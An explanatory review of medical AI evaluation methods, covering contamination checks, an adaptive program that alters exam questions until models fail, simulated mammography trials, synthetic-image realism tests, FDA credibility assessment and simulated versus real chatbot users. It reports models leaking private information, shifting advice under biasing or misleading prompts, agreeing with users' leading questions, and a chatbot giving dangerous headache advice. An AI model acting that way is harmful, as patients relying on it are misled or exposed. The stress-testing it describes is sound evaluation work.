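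Restricting access to test questions makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training, but does not rule it out. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used exams that are not freely available and compared their dates with the models' training cut-offs. A model trained on the questions should do better on exams held before its cut-off than on later ones. The researchers found no sign of a large effect. They could not rule out that the training data included paraphrased questions from study materials, because most companies do not disclose that data.

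Perturbation tests provide only indirect evidence of memorisation. A model that answers correctly without the image may have memorised the answer or inferred it from cues in the text. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark* acknowledges that its blank-image test can't distinguish between the two.

Shuffling the options is not much better. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) argues that a memorised answer should not change when the options move. That is true if the model has memorised the answer's text, but a model that has memorised "the answer is C" would get the shuffled question wrong. A model could therefore pass because of medical knowledge or memorised text, while a failure may come from a memorised letter or just a tendency to pick certain positions.

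The test that replaced the distractors is more informative. A model that remembered the answer to a question should still have picked it among four new alternatives, yet GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to chance. This suggests that it had not memorised simple question-answer pairs, at least on these 175 items, though it might have needed the familiar options to recall an answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal's finding on MedQA also suggests that memorisation is not the main explanation, since accuracy held up on questions the models could not reconstruct.

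Testers can avoid most of the problem by using cases that no developer could have trained on, such as a hospital's own recent records. New variants of old questions help less, because a model may have memorised the originals.

### A search that continues until the model fails

Gu and colleagues decided on their alterations in advance. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) instead used a program that selected each alteration based on the model's earlier answers. They tested each of 16 models on 100 MedQA questions that it had already answered correctly. The program could alter a question in six ways, alone or in combination.

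| Alteration | What changes | What counts as correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | An option such as "none of the options are correct" replaces the correct one | The new option |
| Question inversion | The question asks, for instance, which drugs are not the best choice | All the options except the original answer |
| Choice expansion | The options grow from four or five to eight or nine | The original answer |
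| Narrative distraction | The case gains an irrelevant detail, such as a pet's illness | The original answer |
| Cognitive bait | Three added sentences favour a wrong answer | The original answer |
| Physiological impossibility | One number becomes impossible, such as a temperature of 48 °C, and a new option says the text contains false information | The new option |

The program ran for up to five rounds and stopped at the first wrong answer. It applied every alteration to the original question, so changes did not accumulate. The models also had to allow for more than one correct option, and this instruction alone lowered the median MedQA score from 86% to 80%.

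By the end of testing, the median model had answered 94% of its 100 questions incorrectly. The average error rate was 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open ones. The most robust model, o4-mini, got 69% wrong. In the study's other tests, models leaked private information in 86% of scenarios, changed 81% of their recommendations after a biasing sentence was added, and often gave false information in response to prompts that had misled older models.

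The 94% is not an estimate of how often these models would be wrong in use. It counts a question as failed if any one of up to five attempts succeeds. If each attempt had a probability q of causing an error, independently of the others, then:

- Share of questions failed after n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
- With q = 0.43 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 94%
- With q = 0.61 and n = 3, it is 1 − 0.39³ ≈ 94%

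Nearly all the models failed within three rounds, so a typical attempt may have succeeded about 60% of the time. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't, because some questions are harder to disturb than others and the program learned from its failures. Even so, it shows how repeated attempts can turn a moderate failure rate into a very high one.

Some of the alterations also change the task. Question inversion was the most effective at causing errors, with an average success rate of 60%. It required the model to select every option except the original answer, and a partly correct selection counted as wrong. A model could identify the right drug and still be marked wrong for omitting one of the others. Pan and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign of superficial pattern matching. The errors could equally reflect trouble with an unusual format, which matters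 less in a clinic because doctors rarely ask for a complete list of wrong treatments.

Flawed questions probably raised the figure as well. Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 86% of those with expanded choices were valid, as were 96% of the inverted ones and 97% of those with impossible values. A model is likely to be marked wrong on a question with a faulty answer key, and a search that stops at the first wrong answer will tend to find such questions.

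The study also tested models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. The program chose a criterion that a model's answer had met, altered the prompt once and checked whether the new answer still met it. Across the six best models and 192 cases, the new answer failed the criterion 76% of the time on average. This is stronger evidence of fragility than the 94%, because each case had only one attempt and the models answered in their own words. However, the program designed every alteration to make the model fail that criterion, so the 76% is not a failure rate in use.

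The search is most useful for finding failures, which is what it was built to do. Testing 100 MedQA questions cost about $8 to $12, and a developer could use the errors it finds to improve a model before release. The method also allows rough comparisons between models, because all of them were tested with the same set of alterations and the same limit of five rounds. On that basis, o4-mini was clearly harder to mislead than most of the open models.

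### How realistic the alterations are

To estimate harm in use, a tester also needs to know how often each kind of alteration occurs in practice. Suppose 2% of patients' messages contain a misleading claim and a model wrongly accepts half of these claims. The model would then make errors in answering 1% of all messages because of such claims, even if a persistent search could find ways to mislead it on nearly every question.

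Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies of how medical language models respond to altered prompts, published or posted up to September 2025. They counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician might put such a question to a model in routine work. Eleven studies (33%) used plausible tests, three used a mix, and 19 used implausible tests. In 15 of those 19, the tests were implausible because they deliberately tried to deceive the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right. The preprint version of the study by Pan and colleagues was one of the 15.

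Involving experts helped only somewhat. Eight of the 19 studies that involved experts used plausible scenarios, compared with three of the 14 studies without experts.

The review's standard is useful for judging whether a result predicts everyday performance, but too narrow for judging whether a study is worthwhile. Swapping patients' gender is the most direct way to check whether a model gives men and women different advice for the same complaint, yet the review classed a study that did this as implausible because no clinician would ask for it. The standard also centres on clinicians, while many people who consult chatbots are patients. Pan and colleagues' misleading cues include a patient who insists on a mistaken self-diagnosis, a situation most doctors have encountered. Deliberate deception, such as hiding instructions in an image, also matters if outsiders can reach the system. Chang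 and colleagues themselves recommend using both kinds of test.

### Rewording real cases for newer models

Developers have since replaced the commercial models that Gu and Pan tested. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) tested models from late 2026 with a more realistic alteration. The study used 400 outpatient and emergency cases recorded at a Shanghai hospital between January 2024 and June 2026. Each case appeared in six styles with the same medical facts: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Eight models diagnosed every version three times in Chinese and three times in English, producing 115,200 answers.

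| Model | Lowest accuracy across styles (Chinese) | Highest accuracy across styles (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3% | 94.0% |

Accuracy varied by less than 3 points for each of these models, and the English results were similar. Xia had set a 3-point margin in advance so that the study could show that any effect was small, rather than just fail to detect one. The confidence interval extended beyond that margin for five combinations of model and style, all involving Qwen4-Max or GPT-6.2 Sol. The evidence against a meaningful effect is therefore strongest for the three most accurate models.

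A second measure compared the full text of the answers, and the differences between styles were about as small as those between repeated runs of the same prompt. Xia calls this semantic similarity, but the measure counts shared words or pairs of Chinese characters. The diagnoses are better evidence because this measure could miss a small change in wording that reverses the advice.

The study also shows that a scoring method can create a false alarm. When Xia scored answers by how many key terms from the case they contained, the less standard styles seemed to lower scores by 6.85 points. But the models had mostly repeated the patient's own words instead of the medical terms, and the diagnosis had not changed.

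These results are reassuring about one kind of alteration, but the test was fairly easy. The cases covered 35 common conditions, and the best models were right almost every time, so style had little room to make a difference. Every version contained all the relevant facts, whereas an anxious or confused patient may leave some out. Xia's test involved no missing images and no program designed to cause errors, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do better than GPT-5 or o4-mini under those conditions. Xia limits the conclusion to complete records submitted once. In a conversation, a patient's way of speaking can affect the model's next question, and therefore which facts the patient provides.

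## Simulated imaging trials with virtual patients

A simulated imaging trial uses virtual patients, which are computer models of the body, and a program calculates the image a scanner would produce of each one. Researchers can shrink a tumour or move it into a denser breast, which a corruption test can't do because it starts from a real patient's image. In 2018, FDA scientists ran a simulated trial called VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation). It compared digital mammography, which produces a flat X-ray image of the breast, with digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices.

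### From a digital breast to a score

Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, built the trial in six steps:

1. A program filled a breast-shaped volume with randomly arranged fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, in voxels 0.05 mm wide. Mechanical software then flattened the breast, as a mammography machine does.
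2. The researchers inserted lesions into some of the breasts, at sites where cancers often start. One kind was a spiky mass 5 mm across and 2% denser than normal glandular tissue. The other was a cluster of five calcium specks, each under 0.2 mm.
3. A Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to imitate chance events, followed X-rays from the source through the breast to the detector. It copied a real machine, the Siemens Mammomat Inspiration, including its blur and electronic noise.
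4. Software turned the detector signals into images. For tomosynthesis, it combined 25 exposures spread over an angle of 50 degrees.
5. A reader scored each image for signs of a lesion. In general the reader can be a radiologist or an AI model, but VICTRE used a mathematical formula that tracks how well people detect simple shapes.
6. The researchers compared the scores with the truth and calculated the AUC.

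The researchers know exactly where every lesion is because they placed it there, and they can change one factor at a time. If two simulated scans of the same breast differ only in radiation dose, any consistent change in the scores comes from the dose. Repeating X-rays on a real woman to learn this would be unethical.

### VICTRE and the human trial it imitated

The human trial took about four years. It included 326 women from seven clinical sites, each scanned with both methods, and 31 radiologists read the images. VICTRE had 2,986 virtual patients, 1,944 of them with lesions, and 30 computational readers, each trained on different images. Badano and colleagues matched the virtual patients' breast size and density to those of the women in the human trial.

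| Trial and lesion type | Mammography AUC | Tomosynthesis AUC | Gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICTRE, all lesions | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 (0.006) |
| Human trial, all lesions | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 (0.017) |
| VICTRE, masses | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 (0.008) |
| Human trial, masses | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 (0.017) |
| VICTRE, calcifications | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 (0.004) |
| Human trial, calcifications | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 (0.032) |

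Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall, by similar amounts. Badano and colleagues concluded that a regulator relying on the simulation would have reached much the same decision. The agreement is a fairly weak test, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the human result ran from about 0.01 to 0.08, and any simulated gain in that range would have looked consistent with it.

The calcification results differ in sign. The human result is compatible with no difference between the two methods, but the gap between the trials, 0.074, is about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance would easily explain. Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because both trials showed a larger gain for masses than for calcifications. That is generous, since tomosynthesis did better for calcifications in VICTRE, while mammography, if anything, did better in the human trial. They suggest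 that the results differed because the virtual patients never moved, so the specks stayed sharp, and because any lesion containing calcium was counted as a calcification in the human trial.

The calcifications may also have been too easy to find. On simulated mammograms, the formula detected them better than masses, whereas the radiologists found them harder to detect than masses. The mammography AUC was already 0.971, so tomosynthesis could have improved it by at most 0.029.

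The close match in overall gain partly reflects the mix of lesions. VICTRE had almost equal numbers of masses and calcifications, so its overall gain is close to the average of its gains for masses (0.090) and calcifications (0.027). Radiologists in the human trial reported 85 masses and 29 calcifications. With that mix, the simulated gain would have been about 0.75 × 0.090 + 0.25 × 0.027 = 0.074. This is further from the human trial's 0.043, though chance could still explain the difference.

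Badano and colleagues adjusted the simulated lesions until mammography performance resembled published values, so the mammography AUC is not an independent prediction. To avoid tuning the simulator to the expected result, they did not analyse tomosynthesis performance during development, which makes the gain from tomosynthesis over mammography a fairer test. However, the human trial was already complete, and a prediction published before its result would have been more convincing.

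The simulation also left out some of what makes reading mammograms difficult. It gave the formula the location where a lesion might be, while a radiologist has to search the whole breast. Every simulated mass had the same shape, and the simulation included no architectural distortions or asymmetries, which made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial.

Each virtual patient took about eight hours on an ordinary processor and half an hour on a graphics processor, and the main trial took two weeks of computing. Including development, VICTRE took 1.75 years and, by its researchers' estimate, a third of the human trial's resources. Human trials are still necessary, and in 2024 one with more than 100,000 patients was still comparing the two methods.

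### AI models as the readers

VICTRE evaluated imaging methods, not AI. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (2023), Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues used VICTRE's software to test AI models that detect breast masses. Their dataset, M-SYNTH, contains mammograms of 1,200 virtual breasts, 300 in each of four density classes.

| Factor | Values |
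|---|---|
| Breast density | Fatty, scattered, heterogeneously dense, extremely dense |
| Mass radius | 5, 7 or 9 mm (only 5 or 7 mm in the two denser classes) |
| Mass density | 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue |
| Radiation dose | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the recommended dose |

This gives 150 combinations with about 300 images each, or 44,914 in all. For each combination, the researchers used 200 images to train a neural network, 50 to tune it and 50 to test it. Larger and denser masses were easier to detect. In most cases the AUC was highest in fatty breasts and lowest in extremely dense ones, as doctors would expect. Networks trained on one breast density did worse on others, and their performance fell further as the difference in density grew.

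The paper is inconsistent about dose. Its abstract reports that performance drops at lower exposure but also that it peaks below the recommended dose, while its results section describes the effect as minimal. The results section is safer to rely on, because a test on 50 images can't reliably detect small differences. If half of the images contain a mass and the true AUC is 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.12. Comparisons that reuse the same breasts are more precise, but a hospital should not lower its dose on this evidence.

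Sizikova and colleagues also trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH, which is closer to how a regulator might use the dataset. The scores were generally lower but followed similar trends. The network may have scored lower because it was poor at finding masses or because it hadn't been trained on simulated images, and this experiment can't show which. The trends are therefore more useful than the scores, though the researchers warn that even the trends may differ in real patients.

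FDA scientists followed M-SYNTH with *T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025), a set of 9,000 paired mammography and tomosynthesis images. Their AI models had to locate each mass instead of just reporting whether one was present. Sensitivity again fell in denser breasts and for smaller or less dense masses. Wiedeman and colleagues argue that these factors caused the drops, because the groups are balanced and the simulator controls everything else.

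The argument works for mass size and mass density, but less well for breast density. In M-SYNTH, each density class has its own breast size, to match the population. Extremely dense breasts are the smallest and compress to 3.5 cm, while fatty ones compress to 6 cm. T-SYNTH's denser breasts are also smaller. Thinner breasts scatter fewer X-rays, which should make masses easier to see, so the effect of density alone may be larger than these tests suggest. A simulator could separate the effects of density and thickness, but only if its users vary them independently.

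### How researchers check realism

Some checks compare measurements from simulations with real ones. Badano and colleagues found that radiation doses in VICTRE were within 15% of those in the human trial. Sizikova and colleagues compared pixel brightness in M-SYNTH and real mammograms, using the average, the spread and three measures of the distribution's shape. They found reasonably good agreement, but such statistics can match even if a simulated tumour has an impossible shape.

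Another approach is to ask experts to tell real images from synthetic ones. In a two-alternative forced-choice study, a reader sees one of each and must pick the real one. The share of correct choices equals the reader's AUC for distinguishing the two, so 50% means no ability. Li, Jha and colleagues (2026) simulated PET scans (images of a radioactive tracer in the body) of inflamed neck arteries in *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net*. Five nuclear medicine physicians identified the real image in 54 of 100 pairs. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 63%, so the physicians may have had some ability that the study was too small to detect.

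Readers can score 50% at telling real images from simulated ones even when the two sets are quite different. Liu, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images*, point out that an observer may rely on only one feature of each image. Suppose half the real lesions are 5 mm wide and half are 15 mm, while every simulated lesion is 10 mm. A reader who always picks the larger lesion as real is right half the time.

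The researchers compare human readers with an ideal observer, which uses all the information in an image. For each image f it calculates a likelihood ratio and picks the image with the higher value as real:

- Λ = (probability of f among real images) / (probability of f among synthetic images)

In the example, no synthetic image has a 5 mm or 15 mm lesion, so the ideal observer is right every time and its AUC is 1. If the ideal observer's AUC is 0.5, the distributions of real and synthetic images match. This standard is mainly theoretical, because nobody knows the full probability distribution of real medical images.

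The metric a study reports can also mislead. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), throat specialists trying to tell real images from AI-generated ones had an accuracy of 67% but an AUC of 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUC is the better measure here because accuracy can exceed 50% without any ability to tell the images apart, if most of them are real and the specialists usually answer "real".

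### Why looking real is neither sufficient nor necessary

VICTRE calculated its images from anatomy and physics. Generative AI instead learns to imitate a collection of real images. This can be faster, but it may reproduce the collection's gaps and biases. A common score for such images is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares real and synthetic images using features from a network usually trained on everyday photographs. Lower scores are better, and published values for synthetic medical images are mostly between 10 and 50.

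Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, examined two sets of AI-generated mammograms with ordinary scores of 22 and 43. Some images had breast outlines that don't occur in patients. The researchers trained a program on real outlines and used it to rank the synthetic ones. Three imaging scientists agreed with the program on about two-thirds of the images in the group it ranked most abnormal. Both sets also contained too many large breasts, a fault that can't be seen in a single image.

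*Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) presents an FDA toolkit that looks for both kinds of fault. One measure is the share of synthetic images that break at least one anatomical rule. If 30 of 1,000 simulated head scans break a rule about the skull, 20 break one about lesion size and 10 of these break both, the share is (30 + 20 − 10) / 1,000 = 4%. Other measures compare the variety of the synthetic images with that of real patients. In tests on tissue slides, mammograms and head CT scans, the toolkit revealed biases and gaps in coverage. VICTRE would probably do badly on variety, since all its masses had the same shape.

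A simulated image can also be useful even if it looks artificial. Wiedeman and colleagues acknowledge that T-SYNTH images differ from patients' images in brightness, sharpness and contrast, largely because manufacturers keep their processing software secret. A radiologist might recognise the simulated images at once, but in a test of whether a detector misses small masses, these differences matter only if they change how well the detector finds them.

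People are poor judges of whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones, because AI models can use details that people overlook, as Zech's network did when it recognised the hospital from an X-ray. A more direct check is to run the same model on real and synthetic images and compare the results. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) did this with a disease classifier, using 16,761 real image slices and an equal number of AI-generated ones. The AUC was 0.9996 on real images and 0.9985 on synthetic images. Measures that depend on a decision threshold differed more. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.025 lower on the synthetic images at the default threshold and 0.013 lower after the researchers chose a better threshold using real data.

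Synthetic images can therefore preserve a model's ranking of cases better than its error rates at the threshold a hospital would use. This was also an easy test because the classifier was almost perfect, and a weaker model might show a larger gap.

### Deciding whether a simulator is good enough

Credibility assessment is a documented judgment of whether a simulator is good enough for the decision it will support. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for this, V&V 40, in 2018. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, builds on that standard. The guidance covers simulators based on physics or other first principles. The FDA's January 2024 webinar on the guidance explains that standalone AI models are outside its scope. The guidance could therefore apply to VICTRE's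 X-ray simulation, but not to a purely AI-based image generator or to the detector being tested.

This is how its main ideas might apply to VICTRE if a manufacturer submitted such a trial as evidence:

| Element | Meaning | VICTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | The specific real-world question | Does tomosynthesis on this Siemens machine detect lesions better than mammography? |
| Context of use | The simulation's role in answering it, alongside other evidence | It estimates the difference in AUC |
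| Model risk | How much the decision depends on the simulation, and how much harm a wrong decision could do | High if it replaces the human trial, because a worse method could miss cancers; lower if it only helps to plan one |
| Verification | Whether the software solves its equations correctly, and with how much numerical error | Tests of the compression and X-ray software |
| Validation | Whether the results match independent observations of the real world | A gain of 0.059, against 0.043 in the human trial |
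| Applicability | How closely the validation resembles the intended use | Same machine and similar breasts, but one view per breast instead of two, and fewer kinds of lesion |

The higher the model risk, the stronger the evidence should be. V&V 40 lists 23 factors, such as the number of samples in a validation experiment. The developer defines levels of rigour for each factor, perhaps from a single sample to a statistically meaningful number, and chooses a level that suits the risk. The guidance also treats calibration separately from validation. VICTRE's mammography AUC is mostly calibration evidence, because the researchers adjusted the lesions to produce a realistic value.

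V&V 40 does not specify how closely a simulation must match an experiment. For cases with an accepted safety limit, FDA's catalogue of regulatory science tools includes a method that compares the simulation's error with the gap between its prediction and the limit. Suppose an implant may warm tissue by at most 2 °C and the simulation is typically wrong by 0.2 °C. That error is acceptable if the simulation predicts 0.5 °C of warming, but not if it predicts 1.9 °C, because the true value could then exceed the limit. An inaccurate simulator could pass if its errors happen to be harmless, so the FDA recommends combining the method with other checks. The method is also hard to use for VICTRE, since a difference in AUC has no obvious safety limit.

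In *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024) classify VICTRE's comparison with the human trial as population-level validation, which compares group averages because no virtual patient corresponds to a real woman. They warn that relying on this alone risks getting the "right answer for the wrong reason", as errors in different parts of the simulator may cancel out. The calcification results make this a real possibility for VICTRE. In *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, Aycock, Battisti and colleagues (2024) recommend testing each part separately before the whole trial. For VICTRE, that would mean checking the anatomy, the lesions, the X-ray machine and the computational reader.

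The simulated image reader may be the hardest part of a simulated trial to check. Pathmanathan and colleagues knew of no simulated trial whose model of a clinician had been validated against independent data. Testing AI avoids this difficulty because the AI reads the images itself, so there is no need to simulate a radiologist. But the images then have to be realistic in whatever details the AI uses, and its developers may not know what those are.

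VICTRE's validation also doesn't automatically carry over to other uses of its software. Suppose a regulator wanted to use M-SYNTH to decide whether a cancer detector is safe for women with extremely dense breasts. VICTRE agreed with the human trial on the difference between two imaging methods, averaged over all breast types, with a formula reading the images. The regulator would need to know whether an AI model's performance drops as much in dense breasts on real mammograms as on simulated ones. Checking this requires real images of cancers in dense breasts, which are scarce. In EMBED, a large US collection of breast images, Wiedeman and colleagues had only 98 suitable images of extremely dense breasts with findings to divide among training, tuning and testing.

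## Simulated patients for health chatbots, compared with real users

People who ask a chatbot about their health often leave out relevant facts. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations, describes users who gave incomplete information or asked leading questions, which can prompt a chatbot to agree with a mistaken idea. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

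Developers can test whole conversations with simulated patients, which are language models that play a patient. Medical schools have long used trained actors in the same way, but Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *PatientSim* that actors are expensive and not always available. A language model can repeat the same consultation as often as needed.

### How a simulated consultation works

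1. The tester writes a case file with the patient's symptoms and history, and records the correct diagnosis or level of care.
2. One language model receives the file and instructions for playing the patient. The chatbot under test does not see the file.
3. A program passes messages between the two models until the chatbot gives its answer or the conversation reaches a set length.
4. A person, a matching rule or a third model compares the answer with the correct one.

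Suppose the file describes a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. An exam question would include both symptoms. A simulated patient might just write "my head really hurts" and mention the stiff neck only if asked. A chatbot that suggests a painkiller without asking anything would fail, even if it would have answered the exam question correctly.

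AgentClinic, which Schmidgall and colleagues released in 2024, was an early system of this kind. It has a simulated patient, a component that supplies test results, and a moderator that checks the diagnosis. One version, which *MoBayes* (2026) uses to test a diagnostic chatbot, turns MedQA exam questions into consultations. CRAFT-MD, published by Johri and colleagues in 2025, also tests whether a model can take a history and reach a diagnosis through conversation.

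Tests with simulated patients can show when a chatbot fails to collect the facts it needs. An exam question hides this failure because its writer has already selected the facts. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes earlier results in which language models did much worse when they received information over several messages than all at once.

A case file can't cover every question a chatbot might ask. According to Kyung and colleagues, some simulators reply "I don't know" when the file has no answer, and others report a normal test result. The second approach can penalise good practice, because a chatbot that asks for the right blood test may drop the correct diagnosis if the simulator makes up a normal result.

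Early simulated patients were also too easy to talk to. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (2023), psychiatrists found that one simulated patient was too calm and polite, described its symptoms too readily, and tended to use the language of the diagnostic manual. Extra instructions made it more natural, but the effect faded after the first few exchanges. Adding reminders during the conversation prevented this.

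### Varying how the patient talks

For PatientSim, Kyung and colleagues built 170 case files from real hospital records, covering five diseases common in emergency departments. Each simulated patient also has a persona, which varies by personality (six types, including impatient, distrustful and overanxious), language proficiency (three levels) and memory of medical history (two levels). These combine into 36 personas, and a highly confused patient is the 37th. A tester can use a forgetful persona, for example, to check whether a chatbot asks follow-up questions or accepts the first answer.

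Four clinicians held 108 conversations with PatientSim and gave it an average of 3.89 out of 4 for quality. They had read each persona's description beforehand, so the score partly measures how well the model followed its instructions. The study focused on the simulator, and its results don't show how often a chatbot fails with such patients. Real patients are also often vague about their current symptoms. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) points out that PatientSim's personas control how patients communicate and what they remember, but not this vagueness, and adds it as a further trait.

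Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, measured how a patient's way of speaking affected a chatbot that recommends antidepressants. They derived the simulated patients' medical facts from the records of 58,446 Americans with major depression. For each question, the simulator selected the relevant facts and reworded them to suit the patient's health literacy, so "individual psychotherapy" could become "talked to someone". Each patient was also cooperative, distracted or adversarial.

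In 500 simulated conversations, the chatbot's first choice of medical concept was correct 47.6% of the time for patients with limited health literacy and 81.9% for those with proficient health literacy. Its antidepressant recommendations were also less accurate for the limited-literacy group. This problem probably wouldn't show up on an exam, where the question would include the drug's name and dose instead of "my morning pill for my nerves".

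The size of the gap depends on how the simulator rewords things. "Talked to someone" could refer to a therapist, a friend or a priest, so the rewording removes information. Shawon and colleagues found that the simulator expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately, but this doesn't show that people with limited health literacy talk the way the simulator does. The gap is a good reason to make the chatbot ask "Who did you talk to?" and run the test again, but it is weaker evidence of how much worse the chatbot would do with real patients.

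### An experiment with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared real and simulated users on the same cases. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a next step and name the conditions behind their choice. Naming any listed condition counted as correct.

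The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's figures below come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

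| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without one (control group) | 47% | About 43% |

The chatbots did not help people choose the right next step, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Participants who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical use, so user satisfaction would have been a misleading measure of success.

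The models' exam scores did not predict how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario answered correctly.

### Where the information was lost

Some of the information in the scenarios never reached the chatbots. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with users, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user later mentioned more symptoms in only seven of those 16.

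More information was lost from the chatbots' replies, as people left a relevant condition out of their answers in about half of the conversations that had mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones from the chatbots' suggestions.

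A more knowledgeable chatbot might therefore help less than one would expect. If it mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation but people still left it out of their answers half the time, about 50% would name one, barely more than the 47% in the control group. The chatbot would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most.

Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a bleed, so GPT-4o had some reason to treat the two differently, although Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency. Its advice to the first person was still dangerous, because the same symptoms can indicate meningitis, and a doctor would have asked when the headache began.

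### What the simulated users missed

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They adapted their instructions from CRAFT-MD, telling the model that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. Each simulated user talked to one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. They ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

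The simulation reproduced part of the problem. Accuracy on conditions was 34 points below the models' own score with simulated users and at least 60 points below it with real users. In choosing the next step, simulated users did no worse than the models alone. A likely reason is that GPT-4o still has its medical training when told to act without it, so it can recognise which symptoms are worth mentioning and which suggestion fits them best.

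If simulated users were always better by the same amount, a tester could simply subtract that amount. To check whether their scores at least followed the same pattern, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line across the ten scenarios for each chatbot:

- Real users' accuracy on a scenario ≈ a + b × simulated users' accuracy on it

If b is 1, real users score 10 points higher, on average, on scenarios where simulated users score 10 points higher. If b is 0, the simulated score does not help predict the real one.

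| Chatbot | b for the next step | b for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

All six values are far below 1, so the simulated scores only weakly predicted real users' scores for the next step and showed no clear relationship with their scores for conditions. Bean and colleagues say there was "no relationship at all" for conditions, which is slightly too strong because each line is based on only ten scenarios and the margins of error allow for a weak relationship.

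The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right next step or none did. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot made different choices. A chatbot that misleads one user in five could therefore pass every simulated run.

### Limits of the experiment, and newer models

The participants read about symptoms they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to think clearly. This limitation affected all four groups, so the comparison between people with and without a chatbot is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

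The comparison between people and the models alone is less even. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. This could explain some of the gap between the models' 94.9% and the participants' 34.5%, but not why the models also did better on the next step, where everyone had to choose one option. The researchers added the tests without people, including the simulated users, after registering their plan for the main study.

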